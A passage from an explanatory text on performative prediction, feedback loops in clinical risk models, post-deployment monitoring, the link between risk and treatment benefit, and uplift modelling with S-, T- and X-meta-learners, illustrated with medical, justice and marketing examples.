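A useful model can also appear to get worse. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction* (2020) gives the example of a disease forecast that leads to drastic public health measures. If the measures work, the forecast may later look wrong.

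*Prognostic models will be victims of their own success, unless…* (Lenert, Matheny and Walsh, 2019) describes the same problem in medicine. The more a model and the treatments it prompts improve outcomes, the faster the model will appear to degrade.

*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical model that warns of dangerously low blood pressure in patients with sepsis. Doctors respond with fluids and hydrocortisone, and some of the predicted emergencies never happen. As an example with invented numbers, suppose that without extra treatment, low blood pressure would develop in 30% of 500 high-risk patients and 10% of 500 low-risk patients. The hospital treats everyone whose predicted risk is above 20%, which cuts the high-risk group's rate to 12%. Acting on the model's predictions prevents 90 emergencies, but the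 model's AUC falls from 0.66 to 0.53, and its predictions for the high-risk group seem far too high. A hospital that judged the model by these figures might switch it off.

In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) used a published model based on health records to show how acting on a model's alerts can make it appear less accurate. When the model raised an alert for an untreated patient, they sometimes added a treatment to the data and, if that patient had a bad outcome, sometimes changed it to a good one. The measured AUC fell substantially as treatments became more frequent and more effective, although the model's predictions and underlying accuracy had not changed.

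### What retraining does

The usual response to falling accuracy is to retrain the model on recent data. In the sepsis example, those data come from a hospital that treats every high-risk patient. In the mixture identity, e(x) has moved from 0 to 1 for this group, so the retrained model estimates their treated risk instead of their untreated risk. It predicts 12% for them, below the 20% threshold, so the alerts stop, the extra treatment stops, and the rate returns to 30%. Retraining again would restart the alerts. Lenert and colleagues therefore warn that refitting may not always be the best response.

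Retraining can also entrench a harmful decision. Balcarcel and colleagues describe a hypothetical model used to decide who should receive ECMO, in which a machine adds oxygen to the blood outside the body. The hospital does not offer ECMO to patients whose predicted chance of survival is below 10%. The model predicts 9% for a patient with severe lung failure who has had a stem-cell transplant, so the patient does not receive ECMO and dies. After several years of such decisions, the retrained model predicts 0% for similar patients. ECMO may have improved since then, but the hospital has no new data on how these patients would do with it.

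The same would happen to the radiotherapy model. After retraining, it would predict 30% survival for patients with fast-growing tumours, and the centre would go on withholding treatment. The new model would be perfectly calibrated, with an AUC of 0.70, and would stay calibrated because the policy would no longer be changing. The extra deaths would continue, but the centre would no longer see the mismatch between 50% predicted survival and 30% actual survival that could have alerted it to the harm.

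### The theory of performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) develops a general theory of predictions that change what they predict. In one example, a bank charges a high interest rate to applicants it considers likely to default, and the higher payments make default more likely.

In ordinary machine learning, the data come from a fixed distribution. In this theory, the distribution D(θ) depends on the parameters θ of the model in use. The *performative risk* of a model is its average loss on the data that result from using it:

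PR(θ) = E[ℓ(Z; θ)], with Z drawn from D(θ).

Here Z is a person's features and outcome, and ℓ is the loss, such as squared error. A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. It is *performatively stable* if it is the best model for the data it produces, so that retraining on that data would leave it unchanged.

Perdomo and colleagues use a biased coin to show that a forecast can be stable under retraining without having the lowest possible error. In a version with numbers, the coin lands heads 70% of the time when the forecast is 50%, and each extra percentage point on the forecast raises the chance of heads by a fifth of a point. Retraining moves the forecast from 50% to 70%, then to 74% and 74.8%, and eventually to 75%, where it stays because it is correct. But a forecast of 83% would have a slightly lower average squared error, 0.183 instead of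 0.188, although the coin would then land heads only 77% of the time. The higher forecast makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the error by more than the forecast's inaccuracy adds.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a stable model if the loss function is smooth and strongly convex (curved enough to have a single clear minimum) and small changes in the model cause only small changes in the data. Without these conditions, retraining may never converge. In the sepsis example, a small change that moves the prediction across the 20% threshold starts or stops treatment for the whole group. No prediction is stable, because any prediction above 20% leads to a rate of 12% and any other leads to a rate of 30%.

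Stable models lie close to optimal ones under the same conditions on the data, provided the loss is strongly convex and changes only gradually. Under weaker conditions they may not, and *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which methods that search for a stable model end up at the model with the highest performative risk.

A performatively optimal model can still be bad for patients if the loss measures only prediction error. When the radiotherapy centre withholds treatment from patients with fast-growing tumours and predicts 30% survival, the average squared error for that group is 0.21. If the centre treated them, half would survive, and the error would be at least 0.25, because an even chance is the hardest to predict. Minimising prediction error would therefore favour withholding treatment even though more patients would die, whereas a loss that counted deaths would favour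 treatment.

Later work has further weakened the link between accuracy and value. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows how to find predictors that influence outcomes but whose predictions are still computationally indistinguishable from the actual outcomes. It then asks whether such predictions are valuable. The survey *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) still describes the field's aim as finding models that work well on the data they bring about, which leaves open what should count as working well.

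### Where the simple set-up stops working

The table of harms and benefits depends on the historical policy having treated everyone or no one, but hospitals usually treat some patients and not others. van Amsterdam and colleagues leave such policies to future work, along with features with more than two values and rules that do not use a threshold.

Two hypothetical cancer centres each have equal numbers of slow-growing and fast-growing tumours. Both used to treat a random half of each group, but then start to treat all the slow-growing tumours and none of the fast-growing ones.

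| | Centre A | Centre B |
|---|---|---|
| Slow-growing: survival treated / untreated | 70% / 60% | 70% / 50% |
| Fast-growing: survival treated / untreated | 50% / 30% | 40% / 30% |
| Overall survival before | 52.5% | 47.5% |
| Overall survival after | 50% | 50% |
| AUC before | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| AUC after | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The AUC rises by the same amount at both centres, but the new rule leads to more deaths at Centre A and fewer at Centre B. Because treatment has changed for both groups, a wider gap between them no longer shows who gained or lost. Patients with fast-growing tumours do worse than before at both centres.

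### How to monitor a model after deployment

van Amsterdam and colleagues do not recommend their table for routine monitoring. They intend it for judging, after the fact, whether a model that went into use without proper evaluation may have done harm. They also criticise guidance from the American and European medicines regulators, which seems to focus mostly on whether a deployed model still predicts well.

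They suggest tracking patients' outcomes and treatments as well, including in important subgroups. This might have revealed the fall in survival among patients with fast-growing tumours. But outcomes can also change because of a new drug, another policy or a long-term trend, so a before-and-after comparison may mislead.

They think the best test is a cluster randomised trial, in which caregivers are randomly assigned to have access to the model or not. The difference in their patients' average outcomes shows the effect of having the model. Balcarcel and colleagues also favour such trials where practical, but note that they are expensive and can take years, by which time the model may be out of date. For guiding care, they prefer models that predict a patient's outcome under a specified treatment, if the data are good enough, and consider a model that ignores treatment the least desirable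 option.

To check whether a model still predicts untreated risk, a hospital could withhold the alerts for a random group of patients. Ansari and colleagues point out that this becomes hard to justify once the alerts are part of standard care. Adding treatment to the model as another predictor can also mislead, because sicker patients are more likely to receive treatment and the model may estimate that treatment raises risk.

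Ansari and colleagues propose a correction instead. They estimate how much the alerts changed treatment and how much that treatment changed outcomes, and use both figures to work out what would have happened without the alerts. In the sepsis example, the alerts led to treatment for half of all patients, and treatment reduced their risk by 18 points, so the model lowered the overall rate by 9 points. To recover the untreated risk of patients with an alert, the hospital divides those 9 points by the half of patients who had one and adds the result to the observed 12%:

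12% + 9% / 0.5 = 30%.

The correction worked well in simulations, but it requires an unconfounded estimate of the treatment effect. It also assumes that the model influences doctors only through its alerts.

Where a randomised trial of the treatment exists, its control group shows how well a model predicts untreated risk. Chen, Sjoding and Wiens (2025), in *Measuring Model Performance in the Presence of an Intervention*, found a way to use the treated patients as well. Averaging the AUC from the two groups can favour the wrong model. Their method instead reweights the treated patients to resemble people who would, or would not, have had the outcome without treatment. In tests on synthetic and real data, it picked the best predictor of untreated risk more reliably than using the control group alone. That model may not be the best at identifying who benefits from treatment.

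If a trial is impossible, researchers can compare patients just above and just below a treatment threshold. These patients should be much alike, so a difference in their outcomes can reveal the effect of crossing the threshold. This method, called a regression discontinuity design, is harder to use when a model keeps learning, because one patient's treatment and outcome can affect the next patient's prediction. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) adapts the design to such models and tests it in simulations of a cardiovascular risk model.

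A hospital also needs to record what happens between a prediction and a treatment. *Evaluating Prediction Model Impact Using Observational Data* (2026) distinguishes between the use of the model, the doctor's decision and the treatment the patient receives. A doctor may overrule a recommendation, or a planned treatment may never take place. The same model with the same threshold can therefore help patients in one hospital and make no difference in another.

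## When is a prediction of the outcome enough?

The pneumonia and radiotherapy models were unsafe to act on because treatment affected the outcomes they predicted. Not every decision has this problem. In *Prediction Policy Problems*, Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues (2015) argue that economists neglect a large class of decisions that need only a good forecast. In their example, a policymaker deciding whether to pay for a rain dance during a drought needs to know whether dancing causes rain. A commuter who sees clouds and is deciding whether to take an umbrella needs to know only the chance of rain, because carrying an umbrella doesn't change the weather.

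### Umbrellas and rain dances

Let u(T, Y) be the payoff from taking action T when the outcome is Y. The gain from acting splits into two parts:

u(1, Y(1)) − u(0, Y(0)) = [u(1, Y(0)) − u(0, Y(0))] + [u(1, Y(1)) − u(1, Y(0))].

The first bracket is the value of acting if doing so doesn't change the outcome, and the second is the value of changing the outcome. Kleinberg and colleagues make the same split using derivatives. Carrying an umbrella doesn't affect whether it rains, so Y(1) = Y(0) and the second bracket is zero. If we ignore the time and effort a rain dance takes, the first bracket is zero and the value of the dance depends only on its effect on rain.

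Suppose the nuisance of carrying the umbrella counts as 1 unit and the benefit of staying dry in the rain counts as 5. The commuter should take the umbrella if the chance of rain is above 20%. How many people carried umbrellas in the past doesn't matter either, because the observed risk in the mixture identity equals the untreated risk when the treatment effect is zero.

Athey (2019), in *The Impact of Machine Learning on Economics*, gives the example of hotels, which raise their prices as they fill up. A chain can therefore use a competitor's prices to estimate how full the competitor's hotels are, but it can't conclude that raising its own prices would bring in more guests.

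### Which joint replacements come too late?

Kleinberg and colleagues applied the idea to hip and knee replacements under Medicare, the American public insurance programme for older people. Surgery costs about $15,000 and recovery takes months, so a patient who dies within the year gains little. They trained a model on 65,395 patients who had surgery in 2010, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims to predict death between one and twelve months after the operation. Overall, 4.2% of patients died in that period. Among the 10% of test patients with the highest predicted risk, 24.2% died.

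A simulation reassigned the operations of this riskiest tenth to eligible patients with roughly median risk who had not had surgery. Across Medicare, this would avoid 10,512 futile operations a year and redirect $158 million. It would also postpone surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have survived the year, nearly four for every futile operation avoided.

This is an umbrella problem only if surgery does not affect who dies. The researchers therefore excluded deaths in the first month, which complications might have caused. They also had to assume that surgery would not give high-risk patients unusually large relief while they lived. As evidence, they found that visits for joint pain, physical therapy and joint injections did not vary significantly with predicted risk. However, they trained the model only on people who had surgery. Surgeons may have turned down some of the patients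 proposed as replacements for reasons that insurance claims don't record, and those patients' risk could be higher than the model predicts.

Susan Athey, an economist at Stanford, discussed this kind of model in *Science* in 2017. According to Chipman (2017), in *Fixing Big Data's Blind Spot*, she objected that predicting who will soon die doesn't solve the harder problem of deciding which patients would benefit most. A mortality model gives the same priority to two patients who each have a 2% risk of dying within the year, even if one can no longer climb stairs and the other has only occasional pain.

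Athey's 2019 chapter adds the assumptions that, once a model is in use, the patterns it learned will remain stable and people will not be able to manipulate their data. For example, if a lender scores applicants by their mobile phone records, applicants may start visiting the parts of a city that improve their scores.

### When the size of the effect is already known

A prediction can also be enough when an action changes the outcome by a known amount. A defendant jailed before trial cannot miss a court date the way a released defendant can, so detention removes that risk entirely. Ranking defendants by their risk of missing court if released is therefore the same as ranking them by the effect of detention on that risk. Whether preventing a missed court date justifies jailing someone is a separate question about how to weigh the benefit against the harm.

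Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues, in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, found that using predictions in bail decisions could reduce every category of crime while lowering the percentage of African-Americans and Hispanics in jail. But they had to estimate what would have happened under decisions that judges did not make. As Liu and colleagues point out, the records do not show how detained defendants would have behaved if released.

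Liu and colleagues also accept that prediction may be enough for a Los Angeles programme that offers cash to people at high risk of homelessness. If the money prevents homelessness for almost everyone who would otherwise lose their home, differences in how people respond hardly matter.

Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Algorithms*, calculated the social return on such uses of algorithms in regulation, criminal justice, medicine and education, and concluded that each offered large benefits at no net cost to the government. They recommend more development and careful evaluation, and do not take their figures as proof that governments should expand these programmes.

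### When does higher risk mean larger benefit?

Most treatments neither leave the outcome alone nor remove the whole risk. For these, ranking by risk is the same as ranking by benefit only if benefit rises with risk. Let Y be a bad outcome, so that the benefit of treatment is

B(x) = μ₀(x) − μ₁(x),

the untreated risk minus the treated risk. If treatment cuts everyone's risk by the same fraction r, then μ₁(x) = (1 − r) · μ₀(x), and

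B(x) = r · μ₀(x).

Benefit is then proportional to untreated risk. A treatment that cuts risk by 25% lowers it by 5 percentage points for someone at 20% risk and by 1 point for someone at 4%. If the side effects are as bad as a 2-point increase in risk, treatment is worthwhile for anyone whose untreated risk is above 2%/0.25 = 8%. A trial can estimate the 25% reduction, and a risk model can estimate each person's untreated risk.

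Many statistical models instead assume a constant effect on the log-odds, which means that treatment multiplies everyone's odds of the bad outcome by the same number θ. The benefit becomes

B(x) = (1 − θ) · μ₀(x) · (1 − μ₀(x)) / (1 − μ₀(x) + θ · μ₀(x)).

The absolute risk reduction is zero when the untreated risk, μ₀, is 0% or 100%, and largest when μ₀ = 1/(1 + √θ), where θ is the odds ratio. For a treatment that halves the odds, the largest reduction is at an untreated risk of about 59%.

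| Untreated risk | Benefit if treatment cuts risk by a quarter | Benefit if treatment halves the odds |
|---|---|---|
| 4% | 1.0 points | 2.0 points |
| 20% | 5.0 points | 8.9 points |
| 50% | 12.5 points | 16.7 points |
| 80% | 20.0 points | 13.3 points |
| 95% | 23.8 points | 4.5 points |

Below a risk of 59%, both assumptions rank people in the same order, so the choice would hardly matter for a heart-disease programme in which nobody's risk exceeds 30%. It matters a great deal in intensive care, or in a college where some students are almost certain to miss a deadline, because with a constant effect on the odds, someone at 95% risk benefits about half as much as someone at 20%.

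Both formulas use the untreated risk, but an ordinary risk model estimates the observed risk. With a constant relative reduction, the mixture identity gives

E[Y | X = x] = μ₀(x) · (1 − r · e(x)).

If doctors have treated all patients at the same rate, ranking patients by observed risk gives the same order as ranking them by untreated risk. Otherwise the order can reverse. Suppose that a treatment cuts risk by a quarter, and that doctors have treated all the patients with an untreated risk of 20% and none of those with an untreated risk of 18%. The observed risks are then 15% and 18%, so the model ranks the second group higher, although treatment lowers risk by 5 percentage points in the first group and would lower it by only 4.5 in the second.

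### What trials show about risk and benefit

Clinical researchers can use risk modelling to check whether benefit rises with risk. *The predictive approaches to treatment effect heterogeneity (PATH) statement*, 2020 guidance from an expert panel, distinguishes this approach from effect modelling. In risk modelling, researchers predict each trial participant's risk from characteristics recorded before treatment, divide participants into groups, such as quarters of predicted risk, and compare treated and untreated people within each group. Researchers can therefore measure the benefit at each level of risk. Effect modelling predicts the treatment effect directly from many characteristics, using interaction terms or the machine-learning methods used in uplift models.

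*Predictive Modeling of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects in RCTs* (Selby, Maas and colleagues, 2025) explains that the panel recommended risk modelling whenever a trial finds an overall effect. The panel recommended effect modelling when researchers already have good reason to think that particular characteristics change the effect, because searching through many characteristics easily produces false findings.

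A review of 65 reports that cited the PATH statement included 31 risk-modelling analyses. The original researchers claimed differences in benefit in 23 of these. In 13 of the 23, the absolute benefit varied with risk but the relative benefit did not, as the simple formula predicts. In five more, high-risk patients also had a larger relative benefit, which makes ranking by risk even safer. But in three analyses only people in the middle of the risk range benefited, and in two only those at the lowest risk did. Treating the riskiest patients first would have been a mistake in these last five. The reports are not a random sample of trials, so these counts don't show how often ranking by risk would fail in general.

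Selby and colleagues judged 87% of the claims from risk models credible, compared with 32% of those from effect models. Part of this gap comes from their scoring criteria, which favour analyses that test a single, well-supported source of variation. They also gave effect models considerable credit for working in a new group of patients, but only 10 of the 41 effect-modelling analyses included such a test.

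Researchers can apply the same approach to ordinary health records if they adjust for confounding. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compares two kinds of blood-pressure drug in three databases. Among patients at low risk of a heart attack, the choice of drug made a negligible absolute difference to the three main outcomes.

### Predicting risk under a stated treatment plan

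Predicting the risk under a stated plan, such as "no statins for ten years", is a middle course between predicting the outcome under usual care and estimating the treatment effect. Van Geloven and colleagues' discussion of QRISK3 points towards this solution. Liu and colleagues note that such predictions are more robust to changes in treatment practice.

Predicting untreated risk asks less of the data than estimating an effect. Developers need exchangeability only for the untreated outcome, and positivity only in the sense that some people of each kind went untreated. Then

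μ₀(x) = E[Y | T = 0, X = x],

and treated patients' outcomes are unnecessary. The requirement is still demanding. Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, in *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, explain that developers generally have to measure every factor that affects both the decision and the outcome. If doctors leave only the healthiest-looking patients untreated, and nobody records how patients look, the predicted untreated risk will be too low.

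A plan that lasts for years needs more detailed records. To predict ten-year risk without statins, developers need to know which patients started taking them, when, and how their health changed beforehand. Dropping these patients from the data would tend to leave a healthier group.

Records from before a treatment existed avoid some of these difficulties, because nobody could have received it. Meijerink, Leeuwenberg and colleagues (2026), in *Treatment effect estimation by comparing observed and predicted outcomes*, describe a Dutch cancer centre that used only conventional photon radiotherapy until 2017 and then introduced proton therapy, which can spare more healthy tissue. They trained a model on the 750 earlier patients to predict the risk of swallowing problems after photon therapy, then applied it to the 93 patients who later received protons. In their synthetic version of the data,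 25% of these 93 patients had swallowing problems, compared with a predicted 47% under photons, so the estimated benefit was 22 percentage points.

That estimate is right only if the earlier model correctly predicts how the people who received protons would have fared with photons. Photon treatment may have improved since 2017. If so, the model would overstate the risk under photons and make protons look better than they are. The model could also understate that risk if doctors chose protons for patients whose cancer had spread further and the model didn't include this. Meijerink and colleagues suggest checking the model's predictions in related groups, such as recent photon patients.

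A doctor can estimate a patient's benefit from treatment by multiplying their untreated risk by the relative risk reduction found in a trial, provided that the reduction is about the same for patients at different levels of risk.

### Can a biased score make better decisions?

In *Causal Decision Making and Causal Effect Estimation Are Not the Same*, Fernández-Loría and Provost (2021) defend outcome predictions on different grounds. Suppose an advertisement is worth showing to someone if it raises their chance of buying by more than one percentage point. If the true effect on that person is two points, an estimate of five is badly wrong but still leads to the right decision, because the estimate only has to fall on the correct side of the threshold.

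An unbiased estimate can lead to the wrong decision more often than a biased one. Suppose acting is worthwhile only if the effect exceeds one point, and a customer's true effect is two points. One method gives estimates centred on 2 with a standard error of 2 points, and another gives estimates centred on 1.5 with a standard error of 0.25. If the errors follow a normal distribution, the unbiased method makes the right decision 69% of the time and the biased method 98% of the time. But if the biased method's estimates were centred on 0.5, it would be right only 2% of the time, and collecting more of the same data would make it wrong even more often.

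Effect estimates are often noisy because they subtract one prediction from another. If the two predictions come from separate groups of people, their variances add:

Var(μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x)) = Var(μ̂₁(x)) + Var(μ̂₀(x)).

*Causal Classification* (Fernández-Loría and Provost, 2022) shows that a single outcome prediction can lead to better decisions than an effect estimate, especially when outcomes and effects are correlated or there is little data on one of the two treatment conditions.

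Researchers compared the two approaches using data on nearly 14 million people from a randomised test by Criteo, an advertising company. They trained one decision tree to estimate an advertisement's effect on purchases and similar "conversions". They trained another to predict conversions without the advertisement, using only the 15% of people who had not been assigned to see it. The second tree was better at finding the people whom the advertisement influenced most, despite having much less training data. People who were likely to buy anyway were also easier to persuade, and they were easier to identify than persuadable people. The comparison covers only one dataset and one pair of algorithms, and a better effect estimator might have reversed the result.

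Some of their other evidence is weaker. They cite an estimate that 35% of Amazon purchases come from product recommendations, but some of those customers would have bought the same things anyway. They also acknowledge that outcome predictions have performed badly in customer retention, where contacting some customers makes them more likely to leave.

Criteo also could not have known from the outcome model alone that its ranking was good, because the comparison depended on randomly withholding the advertisement from some people. But Fernández-Loría and Provost note that evaluating a model usually takes far less experimental data than training an accurate effect model. An organisation without enough experimental data to train an effect model may still be able to test whether its risk scores identify the people who benefit.

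### When risk and benefit come apart

Liu and colleagues give examples of public services that used risk scores without establishing this connection. American unemployment offices have used predictions of how long people will claim benefits to decide who must attend job-search and training services. In one study, the predicted duration was generally unrelated to how much the services helped, so better predictions would not have improved the choice of people to help.

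Officials in Cook County, Illinois, used a score of defendants' risk if released to recommend supervised release, which there means electronic monitoring. The score may be suitable for deciding on detention, which has a clear effect on court attendance, but the effect of supervision is uncertain. Liu and colleagues estimated that supervision reduced missed court dates somewhat more for higher-risk defendants. They also estimated a larger average effect for white non-Hispanic defendants than for Black or Hispanic defendants at similar risk, so a rule based on risk would put some people under surveillance for relatively little benefit. They describe this analysis as exploratory and do not base a firm policy recommendation on it.

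The disagreement with Fernández-Loría and Provost is partly about how often higher risk comes with greater benefit, which has to be settled separately for each programme. It is also about aims, since a housing agency may decide to help the people in greatest need even if others would gain more from the same money. Liu and colleagues accept this as a legitimate reason to use untreated risk, but want agencies to defend it as a moral choice instead of assuming it is also the most efficient.

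### A test for a proposed use

Anyone considering a risk model for a particular decision can ask four questions:

1. Can the action change the outcome that the model predicts? If not, and the payoffs are known, an accurate prediction is enough.
2. If it can, does the model predict risk without the action, or risk under whatever treatment people used to receive? Only the first gives a stable starting point for estimating benefit.
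3. Is there evidence that benefit rises with untreated risk among the people concerned? A trial that reports results by level of risk is the best source. Evidence that the action harms some people is a reason to estimate effects directly.
4. Does the decision require a ranking or a threshold? Filling a fixed number of places requires only the right order, but deciding whether treatment is worth its costs also requires knowing how large the benefit is.

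The pneumonia model fails the second question because it predicted deaths among patients who were all in hospital. A reminder programme that contacts the students least likely to file for aid could pass the second question but fail the third, as happened with Ana and Ben.

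## How do uplift models and meta-learners estimate effects?

If benefit doesn't rise with risk, an organisation has to estimate how much its action would change each person's outcome. Direct marketers faced this problem early, because mailings cost money and many people who buy after receiving one would have bought anyway. Radcliffe and Surry write in *Real-World Uplift Modelling with Significance-Based Uplift Trees* that they became interested in it in about 1996, while building software for marketers. They call the treatment effect "uplift". *A unified survey of treatment effect heterogeneity modelling and uplift modelling* (2020) describes work on the same problem by two separate research communities.

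Most marketers used "response" models, which are trained on customers who received a mailing and predict who will buy, so they estimate μ₁(x), the probability of buying if contacted, rather than the CATE. Counting only the customers who use a coupon from the mailing doesn't solve this problem, because people who had already decided to buy will use the coupon too. The company then pays for the mailing and gives a discount on a sale it would have made anyway.

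### Four types of customer

Radcliffe's 2007 blog post *The Fundamental Campaign Segmentation*, published on Scientific Marketer, divides customers into four types by what they would do with and without contact. The names below come from *Generating Incremental Sales*, a paper from Radcliffe's company, Stochastic Solutions.

| Type | Buys if contacted | Buys if not contacted | Result of contact |
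|---|---|---|---|
| Persuadables | Yes | No | One more sale |
| Sure things | Yes | Yes | No change |
| Lost causes | No | No | No change |
| Sleeping dogs | No | Yes | One sale lost |

One example of a sleeping dog is a customer who dislikes their phone company but may never get round to cancelling if left alone. If the company tries to keep them by calling to offer a new contract, the call gives them an easy chance to leave.

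A company can't tell which type an individual customer is, because it sees what the customer does either with contact or without it, never both. A customer who buys after being contacted could be a persuadable or a sure thing, and one who buys without contact could be a sure thing or a sleeping dog.

As with the drug trial earlier, even a large experiment shows only the combined shares of different types of customer. The bank in *Generating Incremental Sales* mailed a random sample of its customers, and about 1.1% of them bought the product, compared with about 0.9% of those who weren't mailed. Persuadables and sure things therefore made up about 1.1% of customers, and sure things and sleeping dogs about 0.9%. Persuadables may have made up 0.2% of customers and sleeping dogs none, or persuadables 1.1% and sleeping dogs 0.9%, or anything in between. An uplift model estimates the share of persuadables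 minus the share of sleeping dogs among customers with the same features, which is the CATE.

That difference was still useful to the bank. It next mailed the 30% of customers whom a response model ranked highest and made no extra sales, because those people would have bought anyway. When it used an uplift model to choose the 30%, it made about three times as many extra sales as mailing a random 30% would have produced. Stochastic Solutions sells uplift modelling and altered the figures slightly for confidentiality, so independent tests would be more convincing.

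Sleeping dogs seem to exist. Radcliffe and Surry describe a mobile phone company whose campaign to keep customers raised the share who left from 9% to 10%. If the campaign caused that rise, at least one customer in a hundred was a sleeping dog. The company then contacted only the 30% of customers picked out by an uplift model, and the share who left fell below 8%. Stochastic Solutions' *Customer Savability*, a sales leaflet, claims that contact typically backfires for about 30% of the customers companies target because they are at high risk of leaving, but gives no data.

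Companies now use uplift models for much more than mailings. *Heterogeneous Multi-treatment Uplift Modeling for Trade-off Optimization in Short-Video Recommendation* (Zhai, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system at Kuaishou, a Chinese video platform with hundreds of millions of users. The actions are recommendation strategies, and a strategy that makes people watch for longer may also make them watch fewer videos. Kuaishou collected its training data in a randomised trial, then trained a model to estimate how each strategy would change each outcome for each user.

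### Turning a prediction method into an effect estimator

In *Meta-learners for Estimating Heterogeneous Treatment Effects using Machine Learning*, Künzel, Sekhon and colleagues (2017) describe several meta-learners, which estimate the CATE by splitting the task into ordinary prediction problems. An analyst can solve these problems with any prediction method, such as linear regression, a neural network, or a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. Künzel and colleagues call the chosen method the base learner.

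The five best-known meta-learners are the S-, T-, X-, R- and DR-learners. To see how they work, suppose 1,000 patients have the same recorded features. Doctors treated 800, of whom 80 died (10%), and left 200 untreated, of whom 60 died (30%). The propensity score e(x) is therefore 0.8. If exchangeability holds, the treatment effect is −0.20, a 20-percentage-point fall in the risk of death.

All five learners can recover this effect because there are many patients, all of one kind. The learners' estimates differ when patients have many features and there are few patients of each kind. The base learner then has to separate real differences between patients from noise, and each of the five learners fits it to a different quantity.

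### The S-learner

The S stands for "single", because the S-learner fits one model to everybody.

1. Fit a model f(x, t) that predicts Y from a person's features and T.
2. Predict each person's outcome twice, once with T set to 1 and once with T set to 0.
3. Subtract the two predictions:

τ̂(x) = f(x, 1) − f(x, 0).

The hat on τ̂ marks an estimate. In the example, f(x, 1) is 0.10 and f(x, 0) is 0.30.

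Lo (2002), who worked in direct marketing at Fidelity Investments, developed an early version. Radcliffe and Surry explain that Lo fitted a regression with an interaction between T and every other feature. Without interactions, a linear regression would estimate the same effect for everyone, since changing T from 0 to 1 would always add the same number to the prediction.

The S-learner's main weakness is that it can shrink effect estimates towards zero. The base learner treats T like any other feature, and may make little use of it if other features predict the outcome much better. Künzel and colleagues found this in data from a Miami experiment in which canvassers held ten-minute conversations intended to reduce prejudice against transgender people. Among the 501 people in the final sample, the conversations raised tolerance by an average of 0.22 on a scale from −2.3 to 2, with a standard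 error of 0.072. But people's earlier survey answers predicted their later ones so well that the S-learner's decision trees mostly split on the earlier answers instead of on T. Its average estimate was much lower than 0.22, and almost none of its estimates for individuals differed significantly from zero.

Shrinkage helps when the action has no effect on most people. In simulations where this was true, the S-learner usually did better than the T- and X-learners.

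### The T-learner

The T stands for "two" and has nothing to do with the treatment T.

1. Fit a model μ̂₁(x) that predicts Y, using only people who received the action.
2. Fit a model μ̂₀(x) that predicts Y, using only people who did not.
3. Subtract the two predictions:

τ̂(x) = μ̂₁(x) − μ̂₀(x).

Even if both models predict outcomes well, the difference between their predictions can be a poor estimate of the effect, because nothing in the fitting process makes their errors cancel out.

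The problem is worst when the two groups differ greatly in size. Künzel and colleagues illustrate it with ten treated people, many untreated people, and an action that adds one to everybody's outcome. With only ten treated people, a sensible analyst fits a straight line to their outcomes. The untreated group is large enough to reveal two sudden jumps in the outcome, so the analyst fits a more complicated curve to it. The estimated effect is the difference between the line and the curve, so it also has two jumps and appears to vary between people, even though the true effect is the same for everyone.

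Methods that guard against overfitting can cause the same problem. Nie and Wager (2017), in *Quasi-Oracle Estimation of Heterogeneous Treatment Effects*, discuss the lasso, which shrinks regression coefficients towards zero. Suppose each extra year of age adds 10 to the outcome with or without the action, so the action's benefit does not depend on age. The lasso might shrink this coefficient to 6 in a small treated group and to 9 in a large untreated one. The T-learner's estimate of the benefit would then fall by 3 with every year of age.

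Radcliffe and Surry show that equal groups don't always prevent the problem. They generated 64,000 artificial records with two features, one that moved the average outcome by about 50 points and one that moved the treatment effect by only about 5. They fitted one decision tree to the treated records and another to the untreated records. Both trees had the same structure because the first feature dominated the outcome in both groups. Subtracting one tree's predictions from the other's therefore estimated effects for groups that had been formed to predict the outcome. Marketing data often have the same pattern. A mailing might raise purchases from 1% to 1.1%, so most of what a model can learn is about who buys, with very little about whom the mailing persuades.

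In Radcliffe and Surry's experience, subtracting two models rarely works well on real problems. At the bank, mailing the customers chosen this way still produced about twice as many extra sales as random mailing, although the model that estimated uplift directly did better. The T-learner also performed especially well in Künzel and colleagues' simulations when the effect was complicated and treated and untreated outcomes followed unrelated patterns. When the patterns are unrelated, one group's data can't help predict the other's outcomes.

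### The X-learner

Künzel and colleagues designed the X-learner for groups of unequal size. It fills in each person's missing potential outcome with a prediction.

1. Fit μ̂₁(x) and μ̂₀(x), as in the T-learner.
2. For each treated person, impute the effect D = Y − μ̂₀(X). For each untreated person, impute D = μ̂₁(X) − Y.
3. Fit a model τ̂₁(x) that predicts D among treated people, and another, τ̂₀(x), that predicts D among untreated people.
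4. Combine the two models, weighting them by the estimated propensity score:

τ̂(x) = ê(x) · τ̂₀(x) + (1 − ê(x)) · τ̂₁(x).

In the example, a treated patient who died has an imputed effect of 1 − 0.30 = 0.70, and a treated survivor has one of 0 − 0.30 = −0.30. Because one in ten treated patients died, the average imputed effect is −0.20.

A high propensity score gives more weight to the model from untreated people because their imputed effects depend on μ̂₁, which the analyst fitted to the larger, treated group and can therefore trust more. The X-learner also lets the analyst use a simple model for the effect even when the outcome is complicated. With the ten treated people, the analyst would subtract the jagged untreated curve from their outcomes, find that every difference was close to one, and fit a flat line to the differences.

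Künzel and colleagues applied the S-, T- and X-learners to an experiment in Michigan, in which 38,218 registered voters received a mailing that threatened to tell their neighbours whether they had voted, and another 191,243 received nothing. The mailing raised turnout by about eight percentage points on average. With so many people and only seven features, the three learners gave similar estimates. In smaller samples simulated from the same data, the X-learner did best and the T-learner did worst.

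The X-learner's estimates also suggested that the mailing made a small number of people less likely to vote. These people had voted only once in the previous five elections, and they may have been this campaign's sleeping dogs. The average effect was largest among people who had voted three times.

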